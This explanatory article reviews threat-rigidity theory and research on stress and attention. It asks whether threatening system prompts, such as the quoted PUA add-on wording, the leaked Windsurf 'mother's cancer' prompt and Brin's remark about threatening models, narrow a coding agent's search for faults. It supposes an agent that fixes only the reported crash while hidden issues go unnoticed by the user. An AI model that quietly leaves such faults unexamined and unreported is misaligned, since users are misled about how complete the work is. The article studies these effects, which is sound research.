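# Threat-rigidity theory and fear-framed system prompts: does threatening an AI agent narrow its investigation?

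## What is threat-rigidity theory, and why apply it to AI prompts?

Threat-rigidity theory describes how people, groups and organisations behave when they expect serious harm. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that all three take in less information, concentrate control and fall back on their most practised responses. The theory comes from the study of management, but it is now relevant to software because some developers have begun to threaten their AI tools. For example, a developer tells a coding agent, a program that finds and fixes software faults largely on its own, that a better model will replace it if it fails. Developers who write such threats expect the agent to look harder. Threat-rigidity theory, if it applies to such a system at all, predicts that the agent will look at less.

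### The theory as its authors stated it

The 1981 definition of threat is broad. *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival* (Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues, 2023) quotes it as "an environmental event that has impending negative or harmful consequences for the entity". The entity may be a person, a committee or a company. The harm must be still to come, so the expected loss of a firm's main customer is a threat, but a loss that has already happened is not. *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) restates the definition and adds that the harm must touch the entity's "vital interests" and that the entity must perceive it coming.

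Staw and his co-authors argued that a threat of this kind narrows attention and leaves fewer channels of information in use, which they called a restriction in information processing. It also concentrates influence among fewer people and moves it up the hierarchy, which they called a constriction of control. Both changes push the person, group or firm toward its dominant response, the one it has learned best and is most likely to produce anyway. For example, a retailer with collapsing sales might send every decision to its chief executive, stop asking its shop managers what customers want, and cut prices because that worked last time.

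The authors collected no new data. They drew on laboratory experiments on stress, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, for individuals, on research into cohesion and conformity for groups, and on studies of crisis and retrenchment for organisations. They argued that the same pattern appeared at all three levels. They also acknowledged that these literatures define threat and control in overlapping but not equivalent ways, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Control is the clearest example. It is fairly clear what it means for control to move upward in a company, but a single person has no hierarchy for it to move up, and neither does a single AI agent. The claims about information and well-learned responses are much easier to apply to individual people and AI agents.

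For organisations, the theory also includes conserving resources, for example by cutting costs. Halinski and colleagues list this alongside restricted information and constricted control. Amabile and Conti call the combination a "mechanistic shift", the term used in the 1981 paper.

For groups, Staw and colleagues' prediction depends on where members think the danger comes from and whether they expect to win. If members blame an outside source and believe they can win, they unite behind the existing leader, press one another to agree and ignore unusual solutions. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls, dissent appears and control loosens. People who cite the theory often leave out this second prediction, which means that Staw and colleagues never claimed that every threat makes every group rigid.

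According to threat-rigidity theory, rigidity raises an organisation's chances of survival in some conditions and its chances of extinction in others. When circumstances change gradually, the response that worked before will probably work again, and using it quickly saves time. When they change radically, earlier learning no longer fits, and holding on to it makes the danger worse. If the theory applies to debugging, a threatened programmer should do well on a familiar fault and badly on an unfamiliar one.

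In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research that uses threat-rigidity theory, which dates from 1981. They found that the theory is popular but that researchers often depart from its assumptions and core arguments. Among other things, they asked for a clearer account of which threats produce rigid responses. Anyone who applies the theory to software faces the same gap.

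Prospect theory, the account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, offers some support for developers who use threats. It holds that people who face a loss take more risks to escape it. Kahneman also suggested that the prospect of loss speeds up thinking and the search for solutions, so that people consider options they know less well, which is close to what a developer hopes a threat will do. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) compared this theory with threat rigidity in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*. They proposed that people try something new, as prospect theory predicts, when they may lose resources such as money, and return to routine, as threat rigidity predicts, when they may lose control of their situation. Their argument is theoretical, and a threat to replace an AI agent does not clearly fit either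 case.

### Agents and system prompts

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes out an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to choose its next action. The loop usually ends when the model indicates that the work is finished. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) gives Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI as examples of agents that read, change and debug software.

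The user of such an agent normally does not say which files to open or how many. Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accented letter. An agent could patch the line that crashes and stop there. It could also trace the name back through the program, discover that an earlier step saves text in the wrong format, and find the same mistake in places that nobody has complained about. Those further faults are hidden issues, meaning problems that the task description does not mention. If threats narrow an agent's search, it would miss hidden issues, and the user might never know, because the reported crash would be gone either way.

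A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the task. The model reads it at every step of the loop, so a threat written there stays in front of the model for the whole job. Most system prompts are routine. Those published in Anthropic's *System Prompts* for its Claude apps, for example, supply the current date and encourage habits such as using a standard format for code snippets. But a system prompt can also describe what kind of worker the agent should be. WUJI, an independent researcher, compares it to a management style, which makes research on how people work under pressure a natural source of predictions. WUJI cited studies of attention under threat to suggest that frightening instructions might narrow an agent's investigation, then tested the idea in a debugging experiment.

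### Where the threats come from

A fear-framed prompt threatens the model with a bad consequence if it performs poorly. WUJI quotes one example, "if you fail, you will be replaced by a better model", from a style known as PUA prompting. PUA stands for "pick-up artist", and in Chinese internet slang it has come to mean emotional manipulation at work.

The best-known source of the style is tanweai's *pua*, a free add-on for coding agents that borrows the language of performance reviews at large technology companies. Its makers insist it is not a joke. WUJI counted more than 13,000 stars for it on GitHub, the code-sharing site where users star projects they like, and an August 2026 entry in the directory Claude Marketplaces lists 19,800, though stars measure interest more than use. An English edition, skills.sh's *pua-en*, puts the agent on a "performance improvement plan", the formal warning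 that often comes before dismissal in American firms, and gives the purpose as "so you don't dare give up".

The pressure in *pua* rises with each failure, and each new level of pressure brings a new instruction.

| Failure | Part of the wording | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Trust is simple — don't disappoint." | Carry on as normal |
| Second | "The agent next door solved this in one try." | Switch to a fundamentally different approach |
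| Third | "What's your underlying logic?" | Search, read the source code and form three hypotheses |
| Fourth | "3.25. This is meant to motivate you." | Complete a seven-point checklist |
| Fifth and later | "Other models can solve this. You're about to graduate." | Enter "desperation mode" |

The figure 3.25 is the project's mark for passive work, and "graduate" evidently means dismissal. The instructions in the last column matter more than the insults, because an order to drop the current approach and form three hypotheses is an order to search more widely, which would be good advice without a threat. So if an agent running *pua* investigates more, the threat may have played no part. tanweai reports that the add-on raised the discovery of hidden issues by 50%, based on 18 runs on nine bug scenarios with and without it, which works out to one run per scenario in each condition. Those runs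 tested the whole add-on rather than the threats alone. The project also has an encouraging mode, described as "same rules, opposite vibes", and comparing that mode with the threatening one would be a better test of the effect of fear than a comparison with no add-on.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has also said that threats help. He was speaking on the technology podcast All-In, in an episode that All-In's *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder* (2025) dates to 20 May. After a host described getting "sassy" with Gemini, Google's model, Brin replied that not only Google's models "but all models tend to do better if you threaten them", then added "with physical violence", according to Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*. Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* quotes his example, a threat to kidnap the model, which he introduced with the word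 "historically". Brin made these remarks in passing, and "do better" could mean more accurate answers, more effort or simply fewer refusals, none of which is the same as a wider search.

In February 2025 the software developer Simon Willison heard that Windsurf, Codeium's code editor with a built-in AI assistant, had a strange system prompt. *Leaked Windsurf prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes how he installed the program and searched its files for the word "cancer". The text he found casts the model as an expert coder who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment" and must pretend to be an AI. The coder's predecessor "was killed for not validating their work themselves", and the reward for a job done well is a billion dollars. A Windsurf engineer, Andy Zhang, replied that the text was for research and development only and that no production feature used it. The prompt is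 therefore real, but it is poor evidence that companies ship such prompts to customers. Willison noted that the style had been popular a couple of years earlier, and he had assumed that newer models did not need it.

The cancer prompt would not isolate the effect of fear, because it combines a death threat with a sick parent and an enormous reward. It also tells the coder to finish the task "while not making extraneous changes", which could by itself discourage an agent from touching anything beyond the reported fault. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) adapted the prompt for exam questions and tested it on five models alongside plainer threats. They cited Brin's remark as one of the claims they wanted to check, and found no meaningful overall gain. But a multiple-choice exam has no files to open and no hidden issues to find, so their result doesn't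 show whether threats narrow an agent's investigation.

That question has two parts. The first is whether an agent that reads a threat examines fewer places and fewer explanations than the same agent given the same task and the same practical instructions without the threat. The second is whether the cause of this behaviour in people could exist in a model. The usual explanation for people is that perceived danger causes bodily arousal, which narrows attention. A language model has no body, and it is far from obvious that replacement harms any vital interest of a program or that the program perceives the harm coming, as the definition requires. The two parts can have different answers. An agent might search less after a threat for a reason unrelated to fear, for instance because its training text contains many stories of frightened employees who do only what they are told. An agent might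 also have something that works like fear and still search just as widely as before.

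## How does threat narrow a person's attention?

Psychologists usually explain the effect of threat on one person in four steps. The person notices an event and judges it dangerous. That judgement raises arousal, which is bodily and mental activation such as a faster heartbeat and greater alertness. An aroused person uses fewer cues, the pieces of information in a situation that could guide a decision. The person then falls back on the dominant response, meaning the most habitual one. For example, a programmer whose manager has just threatened to fire her might look only at the line that crashed, miss a warning earlier in the log and apply the fix that worked last month.

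Staw and colleagues base their claims about individuals on a chain of reasoning that combines theories psychologists developed separately. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### From threat to arousal

The first step is appraisal, the judgement that something is a threat. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching that is not modulated* gives a common definition of stress, in which a person judges that a situation exceeds their resources and endangers their wellbeing. The same event can therefore frighten some people but not others. For example, a programmer who already has a better job offer may not mind a threat to her current job.

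Researchers can reliably produce the reaction in a laboratory. In the first of two experiments in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023), 40 people held a hand in water at 2 °C for up to three minutes while an experimenter watched, filmed and criticised them. On average they rated the experience 48 out of 100 for stressfulness, compared with 1 for another 40 people who used lukewarm water. Their blood pressure also rose, as did their levels of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. There is little doubt that stressful situations cause this reaction in people, although the ice water caused physical pain, which a written threat of dismissal does not.

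### Which cues people lose first

The third step comes from the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook, who argued in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959) that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues people use. They first stop using peripheral cues, which are only "occasionally or partially relevant", and keep using central cues, which are immediately relevant. For the programmer, the error message is a central cue and an odd value in a neighbouring file is a peripheral one.

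Whether the loss does harm depends on the task. Suppose a task needs two cues and the surroundings contain five irrelevant ones. A calm person notices all seven and sometimes follows the wrong one. Under mild arousal, the person stops noticing the irrelevant cues and performs better. The person starts to miss one of the two needed cues only when arousal rises much further. On a task that needs six cues, this happens at a much lower level of arousal. Easterbrook's hypothesis therefore predicts that the same level of arousal can improve performance on a simple task and harm it on a complex one.

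The hypothesis also offers an explanation for the "inverted U", the idea that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. Textbooks often call this the Yerkes-Dodson law, but Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, tested only how quickly mice learned to choose between a light box and a dark one when they got an electric shock for a wrong choice. They varied the strength of the shock and the difficulty of telling the boxes apart. According to Simply Psychology's *Yerkes-Dodson Law of Arousal and Performance*, a mouse had learned the task once it chose correctly ten times out of ten on three days in a row.

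In the first series, the mice learned faster with medium shocks than with weak ones or the strongest ones. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, however, learning kept getting faster up to the strongest shock, and when they were hard to tell apart, a fairly weak shock worked best. Yerkes and Dodson measured how quickly mice learned, not their arousal or how well anyone performed a skill they already had. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traced how the law changed after 1908 from its original form, which related the strength of a stimulus to habit formation.

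The popular version is also difficult to refute. Unless a researcher says in advance where the peak lies, either an improvement or a decline under stress will fit one side of the curve. Easterbrook's version is more useful because it predicts which information people will stop using.

### What witnesses remember about an armed robber

Eyewitness research provides some of the best evidence for the loss of peripheral cues. In the weapon-focus effect, witnesses who have seen a weapon tend to remember other parts of the scene less well, including the face of the person holding it. *Meta-Analytic Review of the Weapon Focus Effect* (Steblay, 1992) combined 19 tests with 2,082 participants. The presence of a weapon made witnesses only slightly worse at picking the culprit out of a line-up (effect size 0.13) but clearly worse at describing the culprit's features (0.55).

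An effect size of this kind is the difference between two group averages, divided by the normal spread of individual scores. A later meta-analysis, *Of guns and geese* (Fawcett, Russell and colleagues, 2013), found an overall effect of 0.53, which means the average witness to a weapon would score below about 70% of witnesses who saw none. The effect was about as large in real events as in laboratories and simulations, which matters because an experimenter cannot frighten volunteers as badly as a robber can.

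Arousal may not be the cause, though. A gun is unusual in a shop, and people look longer at unusual things whether or not they are afraid. Fawcett and colleagues compared the two explanations and found that the amount of threat influenced the effect, which gives the arousal account some support. Fawcett, Peace and Greve (2016), in *Looking down the barrel of a gun*, judged the effect robust enough to guide legal practice, but particularly emphasized what the witness expected to see. For example, a hunter at a shooting range would presumably take little notice of a rifle.

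High stress also seems to impair memory for central details as well as peripheral ones. Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory*, combined 27 tests of identifying a person and 36 tests of recalling details. Stress lowered accuracy on both, with an effect size of 0.31. If no weapon is present, the culprit's face is arguably the central detail, and Easterbrook's hypothesis implies that witnesses should keep attending to it until stress becomes severe. These experiments also measure memory, so a witness who forgot the face may still have looked at it.

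The psychologists Philip Gable and Eddie Harmon-Jones argue that attention narrows when an emotion carries a strong urge to act (high "motivational intensity"), whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. In their experiments, people looked at large letters made up of small ones. Pictures of desserts and disgusting pictures both shifted attention towards the small letters, while sad pictures shifted it towards the large ones. Easterbrook's hypothesis can explain some of these results because it concerns arousal in general, but a theory specific to threat cannot. If Gable and Harmon-Jones are right, a large bonus might narrow the programmer's search as much as the danger of dismissal.

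### Does stress make people focused or distractible?

Attentional control theory is a more direct challenge. Michael Eysenck and colleagues proposed in 2007 that anxiety weakens a person's deliberate control of attention and makes them more easily distracted by whatever stands out, especially anything threatening. If so, the threatened programmer might jump from one alarming log entry to the next, examining more places than usual but none of them properly.

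Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, combined 51 laboratory studies with 2,486 participants in total. Each study tested mental abilities that support planning and self-control, comparing people who had just been through something stressful with people who had not. Negative numbers in the table mean that stress worsened performance.

| Ability | What a typical test requires | Studies | Effect of stress |
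|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Say whether a letter matches one heard several letters ago | 34 | −0.20 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sort cards by a rule that keeps changing | 6 | −0.30 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignore distracting information | 21 for both kinds of inhibition | −0.21 |
| Response inhibition | Hold back a practised key press when a signal appears | (as above) | +0.30 |

These effects are small. A value of −0.20 would put the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of unstressed people. The effect on working memory was −0.30 when people had a lot to remember and close to zero when they did not, which fits the idea that complex tasks suffer most. An investigation that requires keeping several possible causes in mind is probably closer to the condition where people had a lot to remember.

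On average, stressed people found distractions harder to ignore, as attentional control theory would predict. If stress simply narrowed attention by removing irrelevant information, they should have found distractions easier to ignore. However, this result for cognitive inhibition depends on how the tests are categorized. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had miscategorized many of them, so their conclusion about inhibition might be misleading. In one disputed test, people repeat a list in order, which Dang regarded as a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that earlier research supported the original categories and gave little support to Dang's.

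More recent experiments give Easterbrook some support but have not settled the matter. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EEG Evidence of Acute Stress Enhancing Inhibition Control by Increasing Attention*, tested 32 male students on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word while ignoring the different colour it spells. The conflicting words interfered less when the students were under stress. *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress* (2024) reports two experiments in which stressed and unstressed people's answers indicated that they adjusted their attention about equally well. Electrical recordings from the brain gave some indication, however, that distractors had less influence on the responses that stressed people were preparing.

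It is also unclear which part of arousal narrows attention. Shields and colleagues compared their results with experiments in which researchers gave people cortisol. Stress impaired performance slightly overall (−0.15), while cortisol on its own had almost no overall effect (0.03), even though a fairly small dose raises the hormone four to five times as much as ordinary stress does. People whose cortisol rose more under stress did not show larger effects on working memory or inhibition either. Cortisol is therefore a poor candidate, and anyone who claims that arousal narrows attention still has to specify what kind of arousal they mean.

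### Why the dominant response should win

The last step has its own theory, which does not depend on attention. The American psychologists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence proposed that the tendency to make a response equals drive multiplied by habit strength:

E = D × H

Here H is how well the person has learned the response, D is drive, their general level of motivation or arousal, and E is the strength of the resulting tendency to act. Drive energises every habit that the situation calls up, including the wrong ones.

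Suppose the programmer has two habits when a program crashes. Patching the line that crashed has a strength of 0.8, and tracing the data back to its source has a strength of 0.5. Multiplying by a drive of 1 gives tendencies of 0.8 and 0.5, a gap of 0.3. A threat that doubles her drive raises them to 1.6 and 1.0, a gap of 0.6. Hull also assumed that such tendencies fluctuate from moment to moment, so the weaker one sometimes exceeds the other. If the gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the programmer patches the line about 73% of the time when calm and about 88% of the time under threat. She may patch it even if she has noticed every clue in the log. If patching is the right fix, the threat makes her more likely to choose correctly.

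The social psychologist Robert Zajonc made this idea famous in 1965. Earlier experiments had found that an audience sometimes improves performance and sometimes harms it. According to Seitchik (2016), Zajonc suggested that the presence of other people makes the dominant response more frequent. That response is usually correct on an easy task and wrong on a hard one. Zajonc also tested the idea on cockroaches, which ran faster in company along a straight runway but did worse in a maze, according to FORRT's *Social Facilitation*. *Social enhancement and impairment of performance in the cockroach*, which reports that work, stresses that company strengthens dominant responses "whatever they are", rather than performance as such.

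The mere presence of others may not be enough to make people favour well-practised responses. When 45 university students did a guessing task in which well-practised words competed with less familiar ones, they gave the well-practised words more often if two spectators were watching. Two people who were in the room but not watching had no such effect. The students probably reacted to the chance that someone was judging them, which would mean the effect depends on appraisal.

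The meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues gives drive theory mixed support. People under stress were slower to give up an old rule for a new one, as the theory would suggest. But they were better at holding back a practised key press, which counts against the theory because a practised key press is about as clear a dominant response as a laboratory can produce. Both findings are uncertain. The first rests on six studies with 280 people, and *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports that people got better at switching between tasks after stress. For the second, plausible values for the size of the benefit run from 0.02 to 0.57, so it could be close to zero.

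### Attempts to show that stress strengthens habits

Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf tested the last step more directly in 2009 and 2010. Their participants learned which symbols on a screen usually delivered a sip of chocolate milk and which usually delivered orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, which should have made the matching drink less appealing. In the final stage they chose among the symbols again, but neither drink arrived. Participants who were acting on a goal rather than out of habit should now have chosen the symbol for the unwanted drink less often. Participants under stress kept choosing it as before, whether the stress came before the learning or after the meal.

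Smeets and colleagues repeated both experiments with larger groups, 80 people in one and 95 in the other. They published their plans in advance and had help from the original lead author. They found no shift towards habit in either experiment. The evidence favoured no effect over the predicted effect by a factor of 37 in the first experiment and about 155 in the second.

This does not prove that stress leaves habits unchanged, because the people who had not been under stress also failed to turn away from the drink they should no longer have wanted. They showed no goal-directed behaviour that stress could have reduced. In the first experiment, the meal may not have reduced the appeal of the matching drink enough. That drink lost more appeal than the other, but people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly before the final stage. In the second experiment, people rated the matching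 drink as clearly less pleasant than the other, but this made no clear difference to their choices.

The method itself has problems. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits when a reward has not lost enough of its value. That could produce a false positive as easily as a failed replication. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people experimentally, although extra training reliably creates them in rats. That work was not about stress, but if researchers struggle to produce habits in people, it is hard to show that stress strengthens them.

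Some evidence points the other way. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (2022) measured both choices and brain activity and found that stress affected the balance between thinking about outcomes and responding to stimuli. The effect depended on how much prior training people had. Smeets and colleagues also list earlier experiments in which stress promoted habits only in some people, such as those with poor working memory or a strong cortisol reaction. Stress may well make certain people more habitual, but the claim that it does so to everyone has not held up well.

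### Staying too long with one option

Foraging experiments come closest to testing how widely someone searches. In these tasks, a person must decide when to give up on a source that is running out and look for a better one. A programmer faces a similar choice when she stops finding clues in the file she is reading.

In *Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making*, Lenow, Constantino and colleagues (2017) had people pick apples in a computer game for small amounts of money. A new tree gave about ten apples, and each further harvest gave about 88% as many as the one before. Moving to another tree took 6 seconds in some orchards and 12 in others. The best policy is to leave a tree when the next harvest would bring in fewer apples than the orchard's average over the same time. That meant leaving when harvests fell to about 6.5 apples in the 6-second orchards and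 about 5.3 in the 12-second ones.

Before playing, 36 participants put an arm in ice water and 29 put one in warm water. People whose cortisol rose more stayed longer at each tree than they should have, as did people who reported more stress over the previous month. An increase of one standard deviation in cortisol response was associated with leaving about a third of an apple later, and the same increase in reported stress with leaving about half an apple later.

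The paper's title overstates this evidence. The ice water was the only part of the stress that the experimenters controlled, and being in the ice-water group did not by itself predict when people left. The cortisol result only just reached statistical significance. People with a strong hormonal reaction or a stressful month behind them may also differ from others in ways that affect how they play. Because the experiment found an effect of stress only through these measures, its evidence is suggestive at best.

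Lenow and colleagues also explain the behaviour without narrowed attention, suggesting that stress makes people more pessimistic about what else is available. Staying put is reasonable for someone who wrongly believes that the other trees are poor. Similarly, a programmer could see every file in the list but search narrowly because they expect to find nothing in the others.

Anxiety does not consistently reduce exploration either. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* (2024) found six relevant studies of anxiety. Three linked it to more exploration and three to less. The type of task seems to matter, because all three studies that found more exploration used bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly among options with unknown payouts, like a row of slot machines. Anxious people seemed to explore in these tasks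 to reduce their uncertainty. In a foraging experiment during quarantine, *Emotional reactivity and decision-making under social deprivation* (2026), people whose negative feelings fluctuated more were more likely to stay too long before moving on. Neither their average level of negative feeling nor a general tendency to be anxious was linked to staying too long.

### How firm each link is

The link from threat to arousal is the best supported, as long as the person sees the event as a threat. The link from arousal to using fewer cues is plausible but only partly supported. Witnesses to armed crimes remember less about things other than the weapon, but surprise probably explains part of this, and tests of distraction have found effects in both directions. The link to the dominant response is the weakest. It has a clear theory behind it and some support from research on audiences, but the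 main test of stress and habits failed to replicate, and stress may even help people suppress a practised action.

The evidence for each link is also stronger than the evidence for the whole chain. Researchers usually study one or two links in an experiment, so finding that threat arouses people in one study and that people lose track of peripheral details in another tells us little about whether the arousal caused the loss. The safest prediction from this research is that the threatened programmer would find it somewhat harder to keep several possible causes in mind. It is much less certain that she would open fewer files, and worry might lead her to open more.

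## Does the theory hold for groups and firms?

Threat-rigidity theory predicts that a threatened company will become rigid much as a threatened person does. One reason could be that the people running it are frightened. But Staw and colleagues also described changes in how information and authority move around an organisation, and some of these could happen even if everyone stayed calm.

### How a calm company could become rigid

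*Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), a set of notes on the 1981 paper, gives overloaded communication channels as the reason that threatened organisations process less information. Suppose a software company's largest customer threatens to leave. The product manager normally receives 40 messages a day and reads them all. Now she receives 120 but still has time for only 40, so she reads the ones that look urgent and otherwise relies on what she already knows. She would miss two-thirds of her messages even if she were not afraid.

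The other changes can make this worse. If five team leaders each used to make ten decisions a week and the chief executive now makes all fifty, he has less time for each one and knows less about it than the team leader did. Formal procedures save him time, but they suit problems the company has had before. Cost-cutting may remove the survey that would have shown him why the customer is unhappy.

| Change | Could it happen without frightened members? |
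|---|---|
| Overloaded channels | Yes. A crisis can produce more messages than people have time to read. |
| Decisions move up the hierarchy | Yes, if emergency rules require it. Fear may also make staff keener to hand decisions over. |
| More formal procedures | Yes. A spending limit can take effect automatically when income falls. |
| Cost-cutting | Yes. The company may have run out of money. |
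| Pressure for consensus | Partly. A deadline can cut a discussion short, but members may also keep quiet because they fear blame. |

Someone must still notice the threat, but a finance director can notice a falling bank balance without feeling afraid.

A company's software can also be a structural source of rigidity. In *Software-Vendor Diversification*, Gong, Liang and Ramasubbu (2023) studied 918 large American firms during the dot-com crash and the global financial crisis. They argued that buying software from many suppliers makes a firm more rigid in hard times and so harms its performance, and they found strong support for this. Presumably, changing a dozen suppliers' products at once is difficult. However, poor performance can have many causes, so it is only indirect evidence of rigidity.

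### What threatened teams overlook

Pressure for consensus is best known from the psychologist Irving Janis's work on groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree leads it to a bad decision. Janis blamed much of this on cohesion, the members' attachment to the group. Staw and colleagues noted that every case Janis used also involved an external threat, so the threat may have triggered the groupthink.

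Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve helped to test cohesion and threat together. They used group labels to make some groups more cohesive and threatened the members' self-esteem. Groups that experienced both made the kind of poor decisions that Janis described. In a later experiment, groups in the same position made better decisions if they had an excuse ready for doing badly. The members seem to have been protecting the group's image, which is a different explanation from arousal narrowing their attention.

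*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) reported a more direct test of what threatened teams notice. Twenty-six teams of three civilians planned how to evacuate a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, another logistics, and the third led the team. Messages kept arriving from patrols, local radio stations and family at home, and the team had to work out which mattered. Thirteen of the teams heard that the oxygen in their climate chamber might fall to the level found at 6,000 metres. A physician warned them about headaches, heart palpitations, vomiting and fainting, but the oxygen level never changed.

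The threatened teams opened fewer messages containing relevant "hidden" information (effect size 0.72). They also discussed the plan less (1.05), their leaders took more control (1.17), and their plans contained many more errors (2.06). These results are close to what the theory predicts. The software recorded which messages people opened, so that measure did not depend on anyone's memory.

The number of opened messages is the experiment's closest measure of breadth of investigation, but it is one of the weaker results. Kamphuis's figures come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. The increase in errors is convincing under either test.

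Kamphuis also cites a 1985 study by Gladstein and Reilly as evidence that threatened groups restrict information. The study used a management simulation, in which groups run an imaginary business. Kamphuis considers such simulations realistic but notes that they give experimenters little control.

The evidence that control moves to the leader is more mixed. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each student saw pairs of black-and-white patterns and decided which contained more white. He then saw his partner's answer and could change his own. The partner was an actor on videotape, introduced as either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. Some students expected a small amount of tear gas to enter the room while they worked.

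Stress made students more willing to take their partner's advice, by about the same amount whether they outranked their partner or were outranked. Higher-ranked students stuck to their own answer in 73% of disagreements when calm and 60% when they expected tear gas. For lower-ranked students, the figure fell from 57% to 41%. If stress concentrates control, the higher-ranked students should have become more stubborn.

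This contradicts Kamphuis less than it first seems to. The students saw their partner's answer on every trial, so the experiment measured whether they used information, not whether they searched for it. The patterns had no right answer, which gave the students little reason to trust their own judgement. Driskell and Salas also told the stressed students that only their own score would count for the team, and this responsibility could have made a second opinion more attractive even without the tear gas.

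Expertise can also matter more than rank. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member with no power. Members were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. Control may therefore become concentrated in a crisis without moving up the hierarchy.

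### A company that was cutting jobs

Researchers cannot easily threaten a whole company for an experiment, so most evidence about firms comes from observing those that get into trouble. In 1993, the chairman of an American electronics company with over 30,000 employees announced cuts of 12–15% of the workforce. Amabile and Conti had already surveyed staff there, and they surveyed three more groups during and after the cuts, for a total of 754 people.

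Employees rated the creativity of the work around them at 2.73 on a four-point scale before the company announced the cuts and 2.35 when the cuts were a little over half complete. Five months after the cuts ended, the rating had recovered only to 2.54. Ratings of productivity fell less, from 2.91 to 2.68, and then almost returned to their old level. One would expect this difference if a threat pushes people towards familiar work, because they can continue that work even when they have fewer new ideas. The company's records also suggest that creativity fell. The number of employees fell by 15% while the number of inventions they reported fell by 24%, which is about 11% fewer per person.

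Employees who expected more cuts in their department reported less creativity, but the department's past cuts did not predict creativity. This fits the definition of a threat as harm that is still to come. The relationship was weak, since expected cuts, past cuts and changes in work-group membership together explained only about 4% of the differences in creativity ratings.

Amabile and Conti also asked about working conditions, such as resources, freedom and support from colleagues. Once they took these into account, expected cuts no longer predicted creativity. This suggests that the cuts reduced creativity by worsening working conditions, which is closer to a structural explanation than to a purely emotional one. But the same people rated their working conditions and their creativity in the same questionnaire, and an unhappy employee might rate both low. Some employees were clearly worried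 about their jobs. One told the interviewers that colleagues "don't take risks because of the ramifications".

The study is also limited because it covered one company and surveyed different people each time, with response rates between 29% and 46%. Some of the most creative employees may have left for better jobs, which would lower the average even if nobody who stayed had changed.

Managers may also push such people out. Halinski and colleagues combined a field study of 186 people with two experiments on 975 more. When the firm's survival was under threat, managers gave lower performance ratings to employees with radically new ideas, which made those employees less likely to keep their jobs during cuts. In the field study, employees who made small improvements did better. A firm can therefore become more conservative because of whom it keeps, although the managers who decide may well be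 frightened themselves.

DeBode and colleagues reviewed research on the theory in 2025 and concluded that researchers had done little to develop it in more than four decades. They called for more work on when the theory applies, and for methods that can track rigidity over time and between individuals, groups and organisations. Kamphuis's experiment, for example, cannot show whether a rigid team makes the company around it rigid, and Amabile and Conti could not follow the same employees through the cuts.

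Rigidity may also cause some of the trouble that researchers think causes it. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five young, fast-growing Australian firms around the time of the global financial crisis and found that rigid performance management was likely to add to the stress on a firm. If so, a survey that finds rigidity and crisis together does not show which came first.

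### When losses make managers take risks

Prospect theory is the main rival to threat rigidity in management research, and it predicts nearly the opposite. Suppose a company's directors must choose between losing £1 million for certain and tossing a coin to lose either £2 million or nothing. The average loss is the same, but according to prospect theory the second million hurts less than the first. If the pain grows with the square root of the loss, for example, the certain loss causes 1 unit of pain and the coin toss averages about 0.71, so the directors gamble.

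Research on "problemistic search", in which a problem prompts a search for solutions, leads to a similar prediction. A company that misses its profit target looks for a remedy, and if nothing familiar works, it widens its search. George and colleagues add that the search may extend to options that others in the industry would disapprove of.

George and colleagues expect threats to resources to bring change and threats to control to bring routine, and they use published cases to support this distinction. When the state of Wisconsin reduced its share of the University of Wisconsin's funding, the university tried a new way of arguing for its budget. For threats to control, they describe pharmacists who responded to a challenge to their professional independence by keeping closely to the behaviour their profession approved of.

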